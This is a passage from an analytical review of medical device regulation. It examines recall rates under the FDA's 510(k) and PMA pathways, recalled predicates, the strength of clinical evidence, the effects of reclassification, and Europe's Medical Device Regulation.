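| With a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The 510(k) devices made up 97 percent of the devices with a recall (3,012 of 3,096), but they also made up 99 percent of all devices. PMA devices were about 2.5 times as likely to have a recall (27.1 percent compared with 10.7 percent). Dubin and colleagues also calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur among devices that have not yet had one, and so allows for some devices having been on sale longer than others. It was 2.7 for any recall and 7.3 for a Class I recall. The second figure could plausibly be from 4.4 to 12.1, because it is based on only 16 PMA devices.

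The recall rate for 510(k) devices is about the same in newer data. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* covers 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023, and its figures imply that about 11 percent were recalled. The rate for plastic surgery devices alone was 6 percent.

### Why PMA devices have more recalls

These figures do not show that stricter review makes devices more dangerous, because the FDA generally requires PMAs for the devices that could do the most harm. Those devices would probably have more recalls than lower-risk ones, such as thermometers, however the agency reviewed them. Suppose half of the 310 PMA devices would have had a recall after a 510(k) review, and the stricter review cut this to 27 percent. It would then have prevented nearly half of the recalls, and the table above would be the same.

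Riskier devices have more recalls even when the review route is the same. Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* covers 48,402 clearances from 1996 to 2009, using data the FDA gave the Institute of Medicine. Class III devices accounted for 5.6 percent of the clearances with a recall and 1.7 percent of those without one. Those shares imply that about 18 percent of class III devices had a recall, compared with 6 percent of other devices. That threefold gap is about as large as the one Dubin and colleagues found between the two routes.

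Class III devices on the 510(k) route also stand out in the 2011 count of serious recalls. They made up less than 2 percent of the clearances that Maisel studied, but 13 of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. A PMA might have stopped some of them, but they may also have been hazardous products that would have been recalled anyway. The paper adds that small trials might have missed the faults.

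Recall rates under the two review pathways are hard to compare even within one medical specialty, because the devices can be very different. Among heart devices in the data from Dubin and colleagues, 33 percent of those with a PMA had a recall, compared with 13 percent of those with 510(k) clearance. But a device with a PMA may be an implanted defibrillator, while one with 510(k) clearance may be a blood pressure monitor.

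The FDA also orders further studies of PMA devices more often after approval, and a company that keeps studying its product is more likely to find a fault. Some of the extra recalls may therefore reflect better detection.

The comparison also depends on what counts as one device. When a company significantly changes a 510(k) device, it needs a new clearance, and the new version enters the data as a separate device. A changed PMA device usually gets a supplement instead, and the FDA lists any later recall under the original approval, so one PMA can collect recalls from many versions of a product. For example, the recall of the Sprint Fidelis lead, which the FDA approved in 2004, is listed under a PMA from 1992.

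A later study by Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues allows a rough estimate of this effect. It found about five supplements of the two types most likely to involve major changes for every original PMA. If each of those supplements counted as a device, the 310 PMA devices would become about 1,900. PMA devices had 144 recalls in all, including repeat recalls of some devices, or about 7.5 per 100 devices on this count. The 510(k) devices had 5,218 recalls, or 18.5 per 100, so the ranking would reverse. For Class I recalls, PMA devices would still have the higher rate, at 1.5 per 100 compared with 1.0.

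Earlier studies put the recall risk of 510(k) devices at between two and nearly twelve times that of PMA devices. Dubin and colleagues suspect that some of these studies counted every supplement as a PMA device, including the many that only report a manufacturing change. One study counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices in nine years, while Dubin and colleagues found 310 in ten. Supplements may themselves matter to safety. Medtech Insight reports in *Study: Recall Risk Tied To Device Modifications* that the Riata defibrillator leads, which St. Jude Medical recalled in 2011, had 78 supplements between 1996 and 2012.

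Recall rates therefore do not show which route is better. The comparison supports neither the claim that 510(k) devices are more prone to recalls nor the idea that a PMA does no good.

### Recalled predicates

Comparing 510(k) devices with one another avoids some of these problems, since they all went through the same type of review. Two studies published in January 2023 examined whether devices are more likely to have problems if their predicates did.

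The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* describes the larger study, led by Alexander Everhart. The team used an algorithm to extract the predicates of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. About 11 percent of the devices had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls had a recall probability about 9 percentage points higher than devices that cited none, an increase of 81 percent relative to the average. The estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from about 3 to 16 points, because fewer than 1 percent of devices cited that many recalled predicates.

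The team also found more recalls among devices that cited newer predicates or more of them. They suggest that doctors and companies know less about the safety of newer predicates, and that combining features from several devices can cause unexpected problems, as it did in the DePuy hip. Maisel found the same two patterns but was more cautious about the second. Many applications that list many predicates cover several products, such as a set of diagnostic tests, so they contain more things that could go wrong.

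Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, looked only at Class I recalls. They started with 156 devices on the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021 and found predicates for 127 of them. Of those 127, 56 (44 percent) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Companies had used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 later devices, and for 50 of those 104, at least one later device had a Class I recall.

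Their main result is that a device whose predicate had a Class I recall was 6.4 times as likely to have one itself as a matched device whose predicate had no such recall. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.6 to 11.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The absolute risk is still modest. If the ordinary chance of a Class I recall is 0.9 percent over nine years, as Dubin and colleagues estimated for 510(k) devices, 6.4 times that is about 6 percent.

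Herper (2023) reports in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* that the FDA replied that there had been fewer than 150 such recalls in five years, while more than 120,000 devices had gone through the 510(k) route. Those figures imply a rate of about 0.1 percent, far below the estimate from following devices over time. The comparison understates the risk because it divides five years of recalls by several decades of clearances, including devices no longer on sale.

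Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, made better objections in an interview for *Expert: Studies linking recalled 510(k) devices to problematic predicate products* (Schmitt, 2023). Companies often recall a device to correct it, and Henry saw no reason why the corrected device should not serve as a predicate. The fault may also have come from a later change to the predicate that the new device never copied. And a company cannot avoid a predicate because of a recall that has not happened yet.

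The last objection matters most for Kadakia's study. Only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. The study's abstract says that many recalled devices use predicates with a "known history" of Class I recalls, but in most cases the predicate's recall had not yet happened when the FDA cleared the new device. A ban on recalled predicates would therefore have stopped only a minority of these devices.

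Another explanation is that a device and its predicate can belong to the same product family. Suppose a company gets clearance for a new infusion pump by comparing it with an older model it sells, which uses the same battery. When the batteries begin to fail, the company recalls both pumps in the same week. A researcher who links recalls to predicates will find a recalled device with a recalled predicate, although one fault caused both recalls. Matching devices by type would not remove this effect, because the shared battery is specific to one company's products. Maisel similarly warns that when a device has several recalls, the company may be extending one recall to other products with the same potential defect.

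Even if this explanation is correct, the 510(k) route could still be partly to blame, depending on the fault. A bad batch of batteries from a supplier has nothing to do with the choice of predicate. But if the battery compartment overheats because of its design, and the reviewer accepted the new pump partly because the old one had the same compartment, the equivalence test helped the fault spread. A stronger study would look at predicates that were made by *other* companies and recalled for design faults, and would separate recalls before the new device's clearance from those after it. Shared factories and suppliers would not easily explain a relative risk well above 1 in that study.

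The two teams disagreed about what to do. Kadakia's team called for safeguards against poor choices of predicate, and one of its members, Joseph Ross, told reporters that Congress would have to change the law. In 2012 Edward Markey, then a congressman, had proposed a bill to reform the rules on recalled predicates, but it did not pass. Everhart's team said that regulators would need to weigh several factors before restricting which predicates companies can cite, according to MedTech Dive. It favoured requiring more disclosure, since companies do not have to tell the FDA when a predicate has an ongoing recall. That seems the more reasonable first step, because it would add little burden and would let a reviewer ask whether the new device shares the fault.

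### Trials before approval and recalls afterwards

If weak evidence lets faulty devices onto the market, devices with weaker trials should have more recalls. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*. They tracked recalls up to July 2025 for 193 treatment devices that the FDA approved through PMA from 2014 to 2023.

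Of the 193 devices, 68 (35.2 percent) had a serious recall, a category broader than Class I, and 20 (10.4 percent) had at least one Class I recall. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, while pivotal studies had typically followed patients for six to nine months, according to Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

Most features of the devices, their trials and their reviews had no significant association with serious recalls. But 47 percent of devices that supported or sustained life had a serious recall, compared with 30 percent of other devices. The relative gap was much wider for Class I recalls, at 23 percent compared with 4.5 percent. This again suggests that the danger of the device explains much of the difference in recall rates.

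The design of the pivotal study did matter for Class I recalls, in the direction that critics of weak evidence would expect:

| Pivotal study | Devices with a Class I recall |
|---|---|
| One group, no control | 33.3% |
| One group, nonconcurrent control | 12.4% |
| Several groups, concurrent control | 6.3% |

A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 if study design had no effect. But the numbers behind it are small. If each of the 193 devices belongs to one of these three groups, only one set of whole numbers fits the percentages: 3 of 9 devices, 11 of 89, and 6 of 95. The 33 percent would then come from three devices, and the gap between the two larger groups would not be statistically significant by itself. The differences may also reflect something other than study design, since companies may be more likely to run a trial without a control group when a device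 is for very sick patients with few alternatives.

The lack of a significant association for many features is also weak evidence that those features don't matter, because the sample is too small to detect moderate effects. If a feature divided the 193 devices in half, the study would usually fail to detect a difference in serious recalls of less than about 13 percentage points. A better trial might reduce recalls from 40 to 30 percent, a worthwhile improvement that a study of this size would probably not detect.

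Mooghali and colleagues conclude that premarket evaluation alone has limited power to predict later safety, and they want better surveillance after approval. Their data support the need for surveillance more firmly than the conclusion about premarket evaluation. Recalls often came years after approval, when more patients had used the device for longer. But the study could only compare trials of the kinds the FDA accepts, most of them short, so it cannot show how well longer trials would predict safety.

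Differences in recall rates can also reflect how faults are detected. In another significant result, serious recalls affected 40 percent of the devices for which the FDA had required a study after approval, compared with 23 percent of the rest. The FDA probably required these studies for devices that worried it, and some of the studies may have revealed faults. The studies almost certainly did not make the devices worse.

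See and colleagues (2024) instead started from recalls and looked back at the evidence, examining 137 Class I recalls of 157 heart devices from 2013 to 2022. Only 30 of the devices had undergone clinical testing before authorisation, as MedTech Dive reports, and 18 of the studies had no control group. The share with testing varied widely by route, from 17 of 20 devices with an original PMA to 6 of 25 that came through PMA supplements and 7 of 112 with 510(k) clearance.

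The study did not include heart devices without recalls, so it cannot establish that the lack of testing caused the recalls. Other research suggests that the recalled devices had been clinically tested about as often as other devices. About 6 percent of the recalled 510(k) devices had clinical testing, compared with the usual 10 percent or so of 510(k) applications. Among recalled devices cleared through PMA supplements, 24 percent had clinical testing, while Rome and colleagues found new clinical data in 23 percent of the heart device supplements they examined. If untested devices were much more likely to fail, tested ones should be clearly rarer among recalled devices than among devices in general. The data show at most a slight difference, although the samples cover different years and types of device.

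The study is stronger evidence of how slowly some faults come to light. Companies had typically received 6 to 54 complaints and distributed 953 to 28,446 units before starting a recall, according to Healio (2024). More than a quarter of the devices had more than one Class I recall.

The FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program is a newer test of lighter review. It offers companies faster and more flexible review of devices that could treat serious conditions more effectively, and may relax what the agency expects of clinical trials. Walter Johnson's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (Stanford Law School, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 the FDA had authorised 160 of these devices, and 17 had been recalled. One recall, of a device with a PMA, was Class I, and the other 16 were Class II.

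Johnson thinks a recall rate of more than one in ten for breakthrough devices may deserve attention. The rate is close to the 10.7 percent that Dubin and colleagues found for 510(k) devices, but many breakthrough devices have been on sale for much less time, so the eventual figure will probably be higher. However, some of them have PMAs, and PMA devices have more recalls anyway. The FDA does not publish what help each company received, so nobody outside the agency can compare devices that had relaxed trials with those that only had quicker answers. Johnson also cites a 2020 study in which high-risk devices with priority review tended to have earlier and more frequent recalls than those with standard review. The FDA gives priority to new treatments for serious conditions, which may carry more risk however long the review takes.

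### Which faults a stricter review could have caught

Even a perfect review before sale cannot prevent later manufacturing mistakes. Hall sorted the 118 Class I recalls by cause and found that 61 came from problems that arose after the device reached the market, or about 55 percent excluding counterfeits. Fewer than 9 percent involved a clinical risk that companies might have missed. Hall concluded that more clinical testing before sale would not meaningfully reduce Class I recalls, and that better quality control would help much more.

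The argument about factory errors is sound, but the conclusion about trials goes too far. Hall assigned each recall one primary cause, attributing 42 to faults in the design of the device or its software and none to "failure to identify clinical risk". But trials can reveal design faults. The DePuy hip was badly designed, and the evidence was the number of patients who needed another operation. Longer trials might therefore have prevented some of the recalls for design faults, and Hall's categories cannot show how many.

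Mooghali and colleagues found almost the opposite for their PMA devices, attributing 72 percent of the recalls to premarket causes and only 11 percent to postmarket ones. Part of this disagreement probably comes from definitions. Hall counted manufacturing mistakes as postmarket. Mooghali and colleagues cannot have done the same with all problems in process control, meaning how a factory keeps its production consistent, because these caused 19 percent of the recalls, more than the whole postmarket share. Counting them as premarket would be defensible, since the PMA process includes inspections of the manufacturer. If they counted all of these problems as premarket, the premarket share without them would be about 53 percent.

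Maisel found that manufacturing errors caused 29 percent of all recalls of 510(k) devices and design caused 28 percent. Bad materials or components caused 16 percent, and poorly controlled changes caused 12 percent. A reasonable reading of the three studies is that better evidence before sale could prevent a substantial minority of recalls, and perhaps half of those for high-risk devices. It could prevent fewer recalls if the evidence came from trials as short as most pivotal studies are now.

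The recalls also cluster in a few types of device. Hall found that infusion pumps and automatic external defibrillators, which restart a heart after cardiac arrest, accounted for 28 percent of all Class I recalls. Stricter evidence requirements for those two types would probably prevent more harm than a small increase in what every applicant must submit. See and colleagues similarly suggest requiring clinical testing for types of heart device with many recalls.

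### Predicting recalls from the application file

The FDA could target its demands more precisely if application files showed which devices would fail. Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles (2024), in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, trained a machine learning model to predict recalls from more than 31,000 510(k) applications, using only information the FDA had when it received them. The most useful predictors included the predicates' age and how many recalls they had had, especially recent ones.

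The model scored 0.78 on a standard measure of prediction (the area under the curve). This means that it gives a randomly chosen recalled device a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unrecalled one 78 percent of the time. A coin toss would score 0.5. The model is useful but far from precise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 devices will be recalled, and the risk scores in each group follow a bell curve. If the FDA picked the 100 devices with the highest scores, about 36 of them would later be recalled and about 64 would not.

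Zhalechian and colleagues therefore propose that the model recommend clearing low-risk devices and rejecting high-risk ones, and send those in between to the FDA's experts. In their simulation, this policy cut the recall rate by 32.9 percent, from 10.3 to about 6.9 percent, and reduced the FDA's workload by 40.5 percent. They estimate that it would save the US health system about $1.7 billion a year in replacement costs.

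Those gains might shrink in practice. If companies knew that recalled predicates counted against them, they would choose different ones, without necessarily changing the device. Because the model predicts recalls, it may learn which companies quickly report their own faults, and a policy based on it could punish them for honesty. Rejecting devices because of their scores also blocks some good ones, and the recall rate does not measure what patients lose without them. Using the score to decide which applicants should supply more evidence seems safer than using it to reject anyone.

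The model's success is consistent with Mooghali and colleagues' finding of few useful predictors, because the model had about 160 times as many devices to learn from, and these ranged from simple products to life-sustaining ones. It is easier to tell a risky type of device from a safe one than to tell which of two defibrillators will fail. The 510(k) model could also use the recall history of predicates, which carries information about a company's whole family of products.

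Neither study used much of the detail in the application files. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had a language model read the public summaries of 1,227 AI-enabled devices and record features such as whether the company mentioned clinical testing. The model agreed with human readers about 80 percent of the time on average, while the humans agreed with one another 86 percent of the time. Researchers could use the same method to record the study designs in thousands of files, which would help with the small samples that limit the current evidence. In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a similar attempt to predict recalls of AI-enabled devices, the number of patients in clinical trials was the most influential feature.

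### What a recall measures

All these studies use recalls as a measure of safety, but a recall requires more than a fault. Someone must also notice the fault, and the company must decide to act. The expected number of recalls is therefore:

*faulty devices × chance of detection × chance that the company acts*

Suppose 100 devices have a serious fault, doctors and companies detect half of the faults, and companies respond to 80 percent of the detected faults with a recall. There will be 40 recalls. If better surveillance raises detection to 75 percent, there will be 60 recalls, even though no more devices are faulty. Patients will be safer because companies will have dealt with 20 more faults. Conversely, if a country stops collecting reports of harm, its recall count may fall even though patients are still being hurt.

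In the United States, detecting device faults depends heavily on manufacturers' reports, which have serious gaps. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, describes a BMJ study of summary reports, in which companies bundle many events together instead of reporting each one. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended a program of this kind, but it still allowed the practice through exemptions it never made public. In 57 percent of the summary reports, the company identified no problem with the device or its use. Companies also wrongly listed several events as one, which left nearly 12,000 adverse events out of the count. A fault hidden in such reports will take longer to lead to a recall, if it leads to one at all.

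Companies started between 736 and 865 device recalls a year from 2020 to 2024. According to Johnson, GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) concluded that the FDA does not have enough staff to oversee them.

Some harmful devices are never recalled. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent birth control implant, from the market without a recall, and Dubin and colleagues point out that the FDA dealt with laparoscopic morcellators through warnings and guidance. Surgeons use these instruments to cut up tissue inside the abdomen, which can spread an undetected cancer. Neither device appears in recall counts. Maisel found that only 30 percent of the death reports about 510(k) devices involved recalled devices. If faulty devices caused even a fraction of the other deaths, recall counts miss a good deal of serious harm.

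The class of a recall is also a poor guide to how many people it affects. The DePuy hip recall was only Class II. Dubin and colleagues compare it with the Class I recall of a surgical stapler cleared the same year, and judge that the hip did far more damage to public health. The two best-known failures of the 510(k) route, metal hips and vaginal mesh, were in orthopaedics and gynaecology, yet Hall cited the small number of Class I recalls in those fields as evidence against the route's critics.

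Lighter review could therefore raise the recall count by letting more faulty devices onto the market. It could also lower the count, because a company that never had to study its device closely may take longer to recognise a fault. The joint registries that exposed the DePuy hip avoid this problem because they can show that a device is failing before its maker admits it.

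## What happened when review requirements were changed

When the FDA moves a type of device to a lower class, its makers have less to prove, while the devices already on sale stay the same. Reclassification is therefore better evidence of how review requirements affect safety than a comparison of PMA devices with 510(k) devices, which differ in how dangerous they are as well as in how they are reviewed. A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, because use or reporting may change at the same time. Researchers also need similar devices whose rules did not change, to estimate what would have happened without the reclassification.

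In an invented example, the FDA stops reviewing hospital beds, and injury reports about them rise from 10 a year to 12. Over the same period, reports about a similar product that still needs review rise from 10 to 15. If review of beds had continued, one would expect about 15 reports about them too, so the estimated effect of ending review is 3 fewer reports a year, or 20 percent, even though reports about beds rose. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that reports about the two products would have followed the same trend if the rules had stayed the same.

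### Reclassifications from 1980 to 2015

Rogers applied this method to FDA reclassifications from 1980 to 2015. The December 2025 version of the study covers 12 device types that moved from class III to class II, so new products of those types needed a 510(k) instead of a PMA. They include daily-wear contact lenses, digital mammography systems, spinal fusion implants and machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves. Rogers left out reclassifications that companies had petitioned for, because patent filings for those device types jumped in the year of the announcement. Companies may ask for lighter review when they already have a product to sell.

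A larger group of about 120 device types lost the 510(k) requirement, mainly in 1996 and 1998. They included hospital beds, ventilator tubing and many laboratory blood tests. Rogers treats the loss of the requirement as a move from class II to class I. The 1998 changes implemented the FDA Modernization Act, which also contained the first "least burdensome" clauses.

Rogers compared the reclassified device types with three other groups. For the preferred group, Rogers matched each reclassified type with two types that the FDA never reclassified and that had similar records over the previous five years. A second group contained products with similar uses, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in class III when daily-wear lenses moved down. The third contained types that the FDA reclassified later.

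The method would give the wrong answer if the FDA tended to move a device type to a lower class just as its technology was improving. The history of contact lenses suggests the timing had more to do with procedure. The FDA took about ten years to announce the reclassification of contact lenses, largely because the key data were in companies' confidential PMA files. Rogers also found no sign that patenting trends for the reclassified types and their matches had diverged in the decade before reclassification.

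### From class III to class II

After device types moved from class III to class II, patents and device submissions rose by 140 to 315 percent relative to the comparison groups. A typical device type attracted a firm new to the FDA about once every fourteen years before the move and about once every two years afterwards. Submissions from the least experienced firms rose by about 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced. The PMA requirement had evidently been keeping products and firms out of these markets.

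The effects on safety are less clear. This table shows the average number of adverse event reports per device type per year before the change, and the estimated effect of the change using each comparison group. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

| Move and outcome | Before | Effect, matched types | Effect, similar uses | Effect, later reclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
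| III to II, hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97* | +3.07 | +2.86 |
| III to II, deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | +1.08 | +0.33 |
| II to I, hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77* | −1.12* | −3.39 |
| II to I, deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.14 |

Rogers concludes that adverse events did not change consistently after moves from class III to II, but acknowledges a possible rise in hospitalisations. That rise deserves more attention than the paper gives it. All three comparisons show about three more hospitalisations a year for each device type, compared with one every four years before the move. When Rogers repeated the analysis with three other statistical methods, all nine estimates were positive and six were significant at the 5 percent level. In slides for an earlier conference, Rogers said that such moves may make products less safe.

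Hospitalisations may have risen because more patients were using these products, not because the devices were more dangerous. Submissions roughly quadrupled, so use probably grew a lot. Dividing the reports by the number of procedures would help to separate the two explanations, but Rogers could link only 3 of the 12 types to procedures in insurance claims. The study therefore cannot rule out a substantial increase in risk per patient.

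Rogers's cost-benefit estimate for these moves includes about one extra death per device type each year, valued at $10 million. The estimated benefit is $32 million a year in new patents. The total cost is very uncertain, ranging from a saving of $3 million to a loss of $24 million. The benefit is also uncertain because it depends on the assumption that a fifth of the patents' market value is a gain to society and the rest comes from competitors' lost business.

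Matthew Fiedler, a health policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, questioned that assumption in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, slides on an earlier version of the study. He also argued that the results probably do not apply to class III devices in general, because the FDA chose types that differed greatly from the rest. Rogers accepts that the estimates apply only to lower-risk types within a class. None of the 12 types sustains life and only 3 are implants, whereas three-quarters of the devices in the 2015 audit by Rathi and colleagues were implants. The study is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the FDA stopped requiring PMAs for defibrillators.

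### From class II to class I

Rogers estimates that after devices moved from class II to class I, hospitalisations were 61 to 71 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Deaths also appear to have fallen, by 40 to 70 percent, but the evidence for that is weaker. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72 percent, and the probability that at least one patent in a year emphasised safety roughly doubled. Rogers reports that prices of procedures using these devices fell by 32 percent, but that figure is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a fall of about 27 percent.

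The estimated fall in reported hospitalisations, based on a comparison with matched device types, is 1.77 a year, but the reclassified types had averaged only 0.14 a year beforehand. Since reports cannot fall below zero, the estimate must mean that reports about the reclassified types rose by less than reports about the matched types. If 1.77 is 61 to 71 percent of the expected number, then between 2.5 and 2.9 reports a year were expected and about one was made.

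Fiedler's explanation is that the FDA's adverse event database expanded while these devices were being reclassified. It began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, the year the FDA first moved a large group of devices from class II to class I. If manufacturers of the matched devices had more events to report, reports for those devices would have risen faster after 1996 even if reclassification had no effect. The similar trends before 1996 offer little reassurance because there were so few reports then. Fiedler also asked why the FDA had originally put the reclassified devices in a different class from their supposed matches.

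Rogers now has several replies to the point about reporting. The best follows one of Fiedler's suggestions and separately analyzes reports from everyone except manufacturers. Serious events fell in those reports too, so the arrival of manufacturers' reports in 1996 cannot fully explain the decline. Rogers also divided serious events by the number of procedures for 15 types that could be linked to insurance claims, and found a similar or slightly stronger decline.

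From about seven years after the change, the reclassified types also had roughly 0.5 fewer recalls a year than their matches, a reduction of about 50 percent. Recalls do not depend on the adverse event database in the same way, so they are useful supporting evidence. But the recall data begin in 2000, after both main rounds of reclassification, so they cannot show whether the two groups had similar recall rates before the change.

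These replies make it fairly unlikely that moves from class II to I caused a large increase in harm. They are weaker evidence that the moves cut hospitalisations by two-thirds. In earlier slides, Rogers reported a 25 percent fall in severe events, so the size of the improvement seems to depend heavily on the data and comparisons used.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for review

Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to liability. In the 1990s, many courts treated 510(k) clearance as a defence against injury suits. Makers lost that defence when their devices no longer needed clearance, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Shavell's theory predicts that firms with more assets will respond more strongly, and Rogers found this pattern. Larger firms became more than 150 percent more likely to file a patent that emphasised safety, while serious events fell less among smaller firms. But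 this comparison includes only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out most of the start-ups that lawsuits are least likely to deter.

The FDA removed review for more than 200 other class II device types in 2015. Most of their makers were already exposed to lawsuits, so Rogers's theory predicts no safety improvement. Hospitalisations, deaths and life-threatening events did not change significantly, and neither did recalls over periods of up to eight years. The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years, so firms did respond to the change even though safety did not measurably improve.

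Rogers takes the 2015 result as evidence for the liability explanation and against the idea that deregulation itself reduces reporting. But one would expect the same result if Fiedler is right about the 1990s, because the database was not adding a major new group of reporters in 2015, so the distortion that might have produced the earlier improvement was absent. The result therefore cannot decide between the two explanations, but it is better evidence that removing 510(k) review from low-risk devices need not increase harm.

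The timing of *Medtronic v. Lohr* also weakens the liability explanation. The Supreme Court decided in 1996 that 510(k) clearance did not block most injury suits. By 1998, when the FDA exempted some class II devices from review, both those devices and the ones that stayed under review had therefore already lost much of their legal protection. Unless lower courts took several years to apply the decision, the 1998 exemptions should have changed liability less than Rogers's explanation requires.

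### How long a device has been on the market

Rogers also proposes that lighter review is safer for mature technologies than for new ones. Engineers and regulators learn how a product fails as it is used, and can turn that knowledge into standards, so reviewers have less to discover before sale. This resembles the legal reason for putting a device in class II, which is that the FDA knows enough about its risks to write special controls.

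To test the idea, Rogers dated each type from its earliest clinical study, patent or FDA submission, then compared its age with the change in the share of its adverse event reports that were serious. For moves from class III to II, each extra decade of age lowered the estimated change by about 5 percentage points. The fitted line reached zero at about 30 years, so the model predicts that the serious share rises after reclassification for younger types and falls for older ones. For moves from class II to I, the line reached zero at about 63 years.

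The thresholds are too uncertain to use as rules. Rogers fitted the 30-year line with a seven-coefficient model to only 25 types, including some that companies had petitioned to move. The 63-year line uses 293 types, but its slope is not significant at the 5 percent level. When Rogers used the number of serious events instead of their share, neither slope was significant at that level. Some ages are also rough because Rogers used a language model to date many of the types.

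According to Rogers, more than 80 percent of current class III types are over 30 years old, and a quarter of class II types are over 63. Rogers calls them a sizeable pool of candidates for lighter review. But the age of a type is a poor guide to the safety of a new design. Metal-on-metal hips had been around for more than 30 years when the FDA cleared the DePuy ASR, so they would have passed the lower threshold. Yet surgeons had learned to stop using the older designs. A regulator would need to check what people had learned from a device's years on the market, as well as the number of years.

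### What European doctors learned from American trials

Rogers's study measures harm, but evidence also helps doctors choose between products. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) estimates the value of that information for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries, using data on prices and use at many hospitals in Europe and the United States from 2004 to 2013.

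The FDA and the European Union (EU) both required evidence that stents were safe, but only the FDA also required proof that they were effective, often from a large randomised trial. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies assessed the stents. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, European patients got it 10 months earlier. But only 20 percent of the stents sold solely in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85 percent of those the FDA had approved. These trials averaged 280 patients for Europe-only stents and 1,313 for FDA-approved ones.

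Grennan and Town compared stents within Europe. Comparing patients in Europe and America would have raised the same problem as comparing PMA and 510(k) devices, because much else differs between the two places. Some of the stents European doctors were using were also in American trials, and the rest were not. The stents in trials were better on average from the start, but doctors were about equally uncertain about the quality of both groups. Over time, use of the stents in trials rose and became steadier, while use of the others did neither. Doctors apparently learned from the trials and preferred products they knew more about, as Carpenter and colleagues' model of confidence predicts.

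Doctors in Europe learned almost nothing from using the stents. This did not surprise Grennan and Town, because nobody there was systematically linking each stent to the patient's outcome. If a regulator requires evidence after a product goes on sale instead of before, someone has to collect the data, because ordinary use cannot be expected to provide it.

Grennan and Town then built a model to estimate how much testing would maximise the total benefit to patients and makers. The best policy required trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than the EU did, and US policy was statistically indistinguishable from it. Requiring more testing could have raised the total benefit in Europe by 3 to 7 percent. Europe was already benefiting from the stricter US rules. If the FDA had required only as much testing as the EU did, the total benefit in Europe would have fallen by 6.4 percent.

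In the model, the best trial length is shorter when trials are expensive and longer when existing products are good, because patients with good alternatives lose less by waiting. Better data collection after devices go on sale could also justify shorter trials. If that data were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, total benefit would rise by 15 to 18 percent, but no real system comes close to meeting both conditions.

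This study supports requiring evidence of effectiveness for one kind of high-risk device, but it cannot show what happens when regulators require less proof of safety, since both systems required that proof. The stent market is also unusually well informed, with many patients and specialists who follow new trials closely. The results are compatible with Rogers's because Rogers studied lower-risk device types that the FDA had selected for lighter review, while Grennan and Town studied an implant whose quality doctors could not judge without trials.

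### Europe's stricter Regulation and its proposed revision

In 2017, the EU moved in the direction that Grennan and Town's estimates support. Its Medical Device Regulation required more data on high-risk devices before and after sale, and introduced panels of independent specialists to give opinions on notified bodies' assessments of some devices.

The Regulation requires "sufficient" clinical evidence but does not make clear what is sufficient. Fraser and colleagues explain that common specifications were supposed to settle this, but the EU has not developed them. Manufacturers choose their own study designs, and notified bodies may not tell them in advance which designs they would accept. A company can therefore run an expensive trial and learn only afterwards that its design is not acceptable. The 1997 US clause on PMAs avoids much of this problem by letting a company ask the FDA what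 evidence it will require.

The effects on supply are disputed and hard to attribute to the evidence requirements. Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, blames the current framework for backlogs, high costs and reduced availability of some devices, but gives no figures. Gemmell traces the backlogs to a shortage of notified bodies, which would delay approvals even if the evidence requirements were modest. A drop in the number of available devices is also a poor measure of what patients lose. In Grennan and Town's data, 81 percent of the stent models sold in Europe never reached the United States, but they made up only 23 percent of the stents that European doctors used.

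Measuring the effect on safety is harder still. Grennan and Town noted that the EU had no public database of device introductions or recalls, so researchers could not follow European devices from approval to recall as they can in the United States. The Regulation also covers all classes of device, so there is no obvious group of unaffected European devices to compare against. Gemmell's complaints about supply and the law's stricter wording do not establish whether patients became safer.

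*How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* (Hoogervorst, Nelissen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the specialist panels disagreed with the notified bodies' assessments in most of their published opinions. The panels also criticised the weak methods of the clinical studies. This suggests that, even under the stricter requirements, some manufacturers were still submitting weak studies and notified bodies were accepting them. The opinions cover novel, high-risk devices, so they may not represent the rest of the market.

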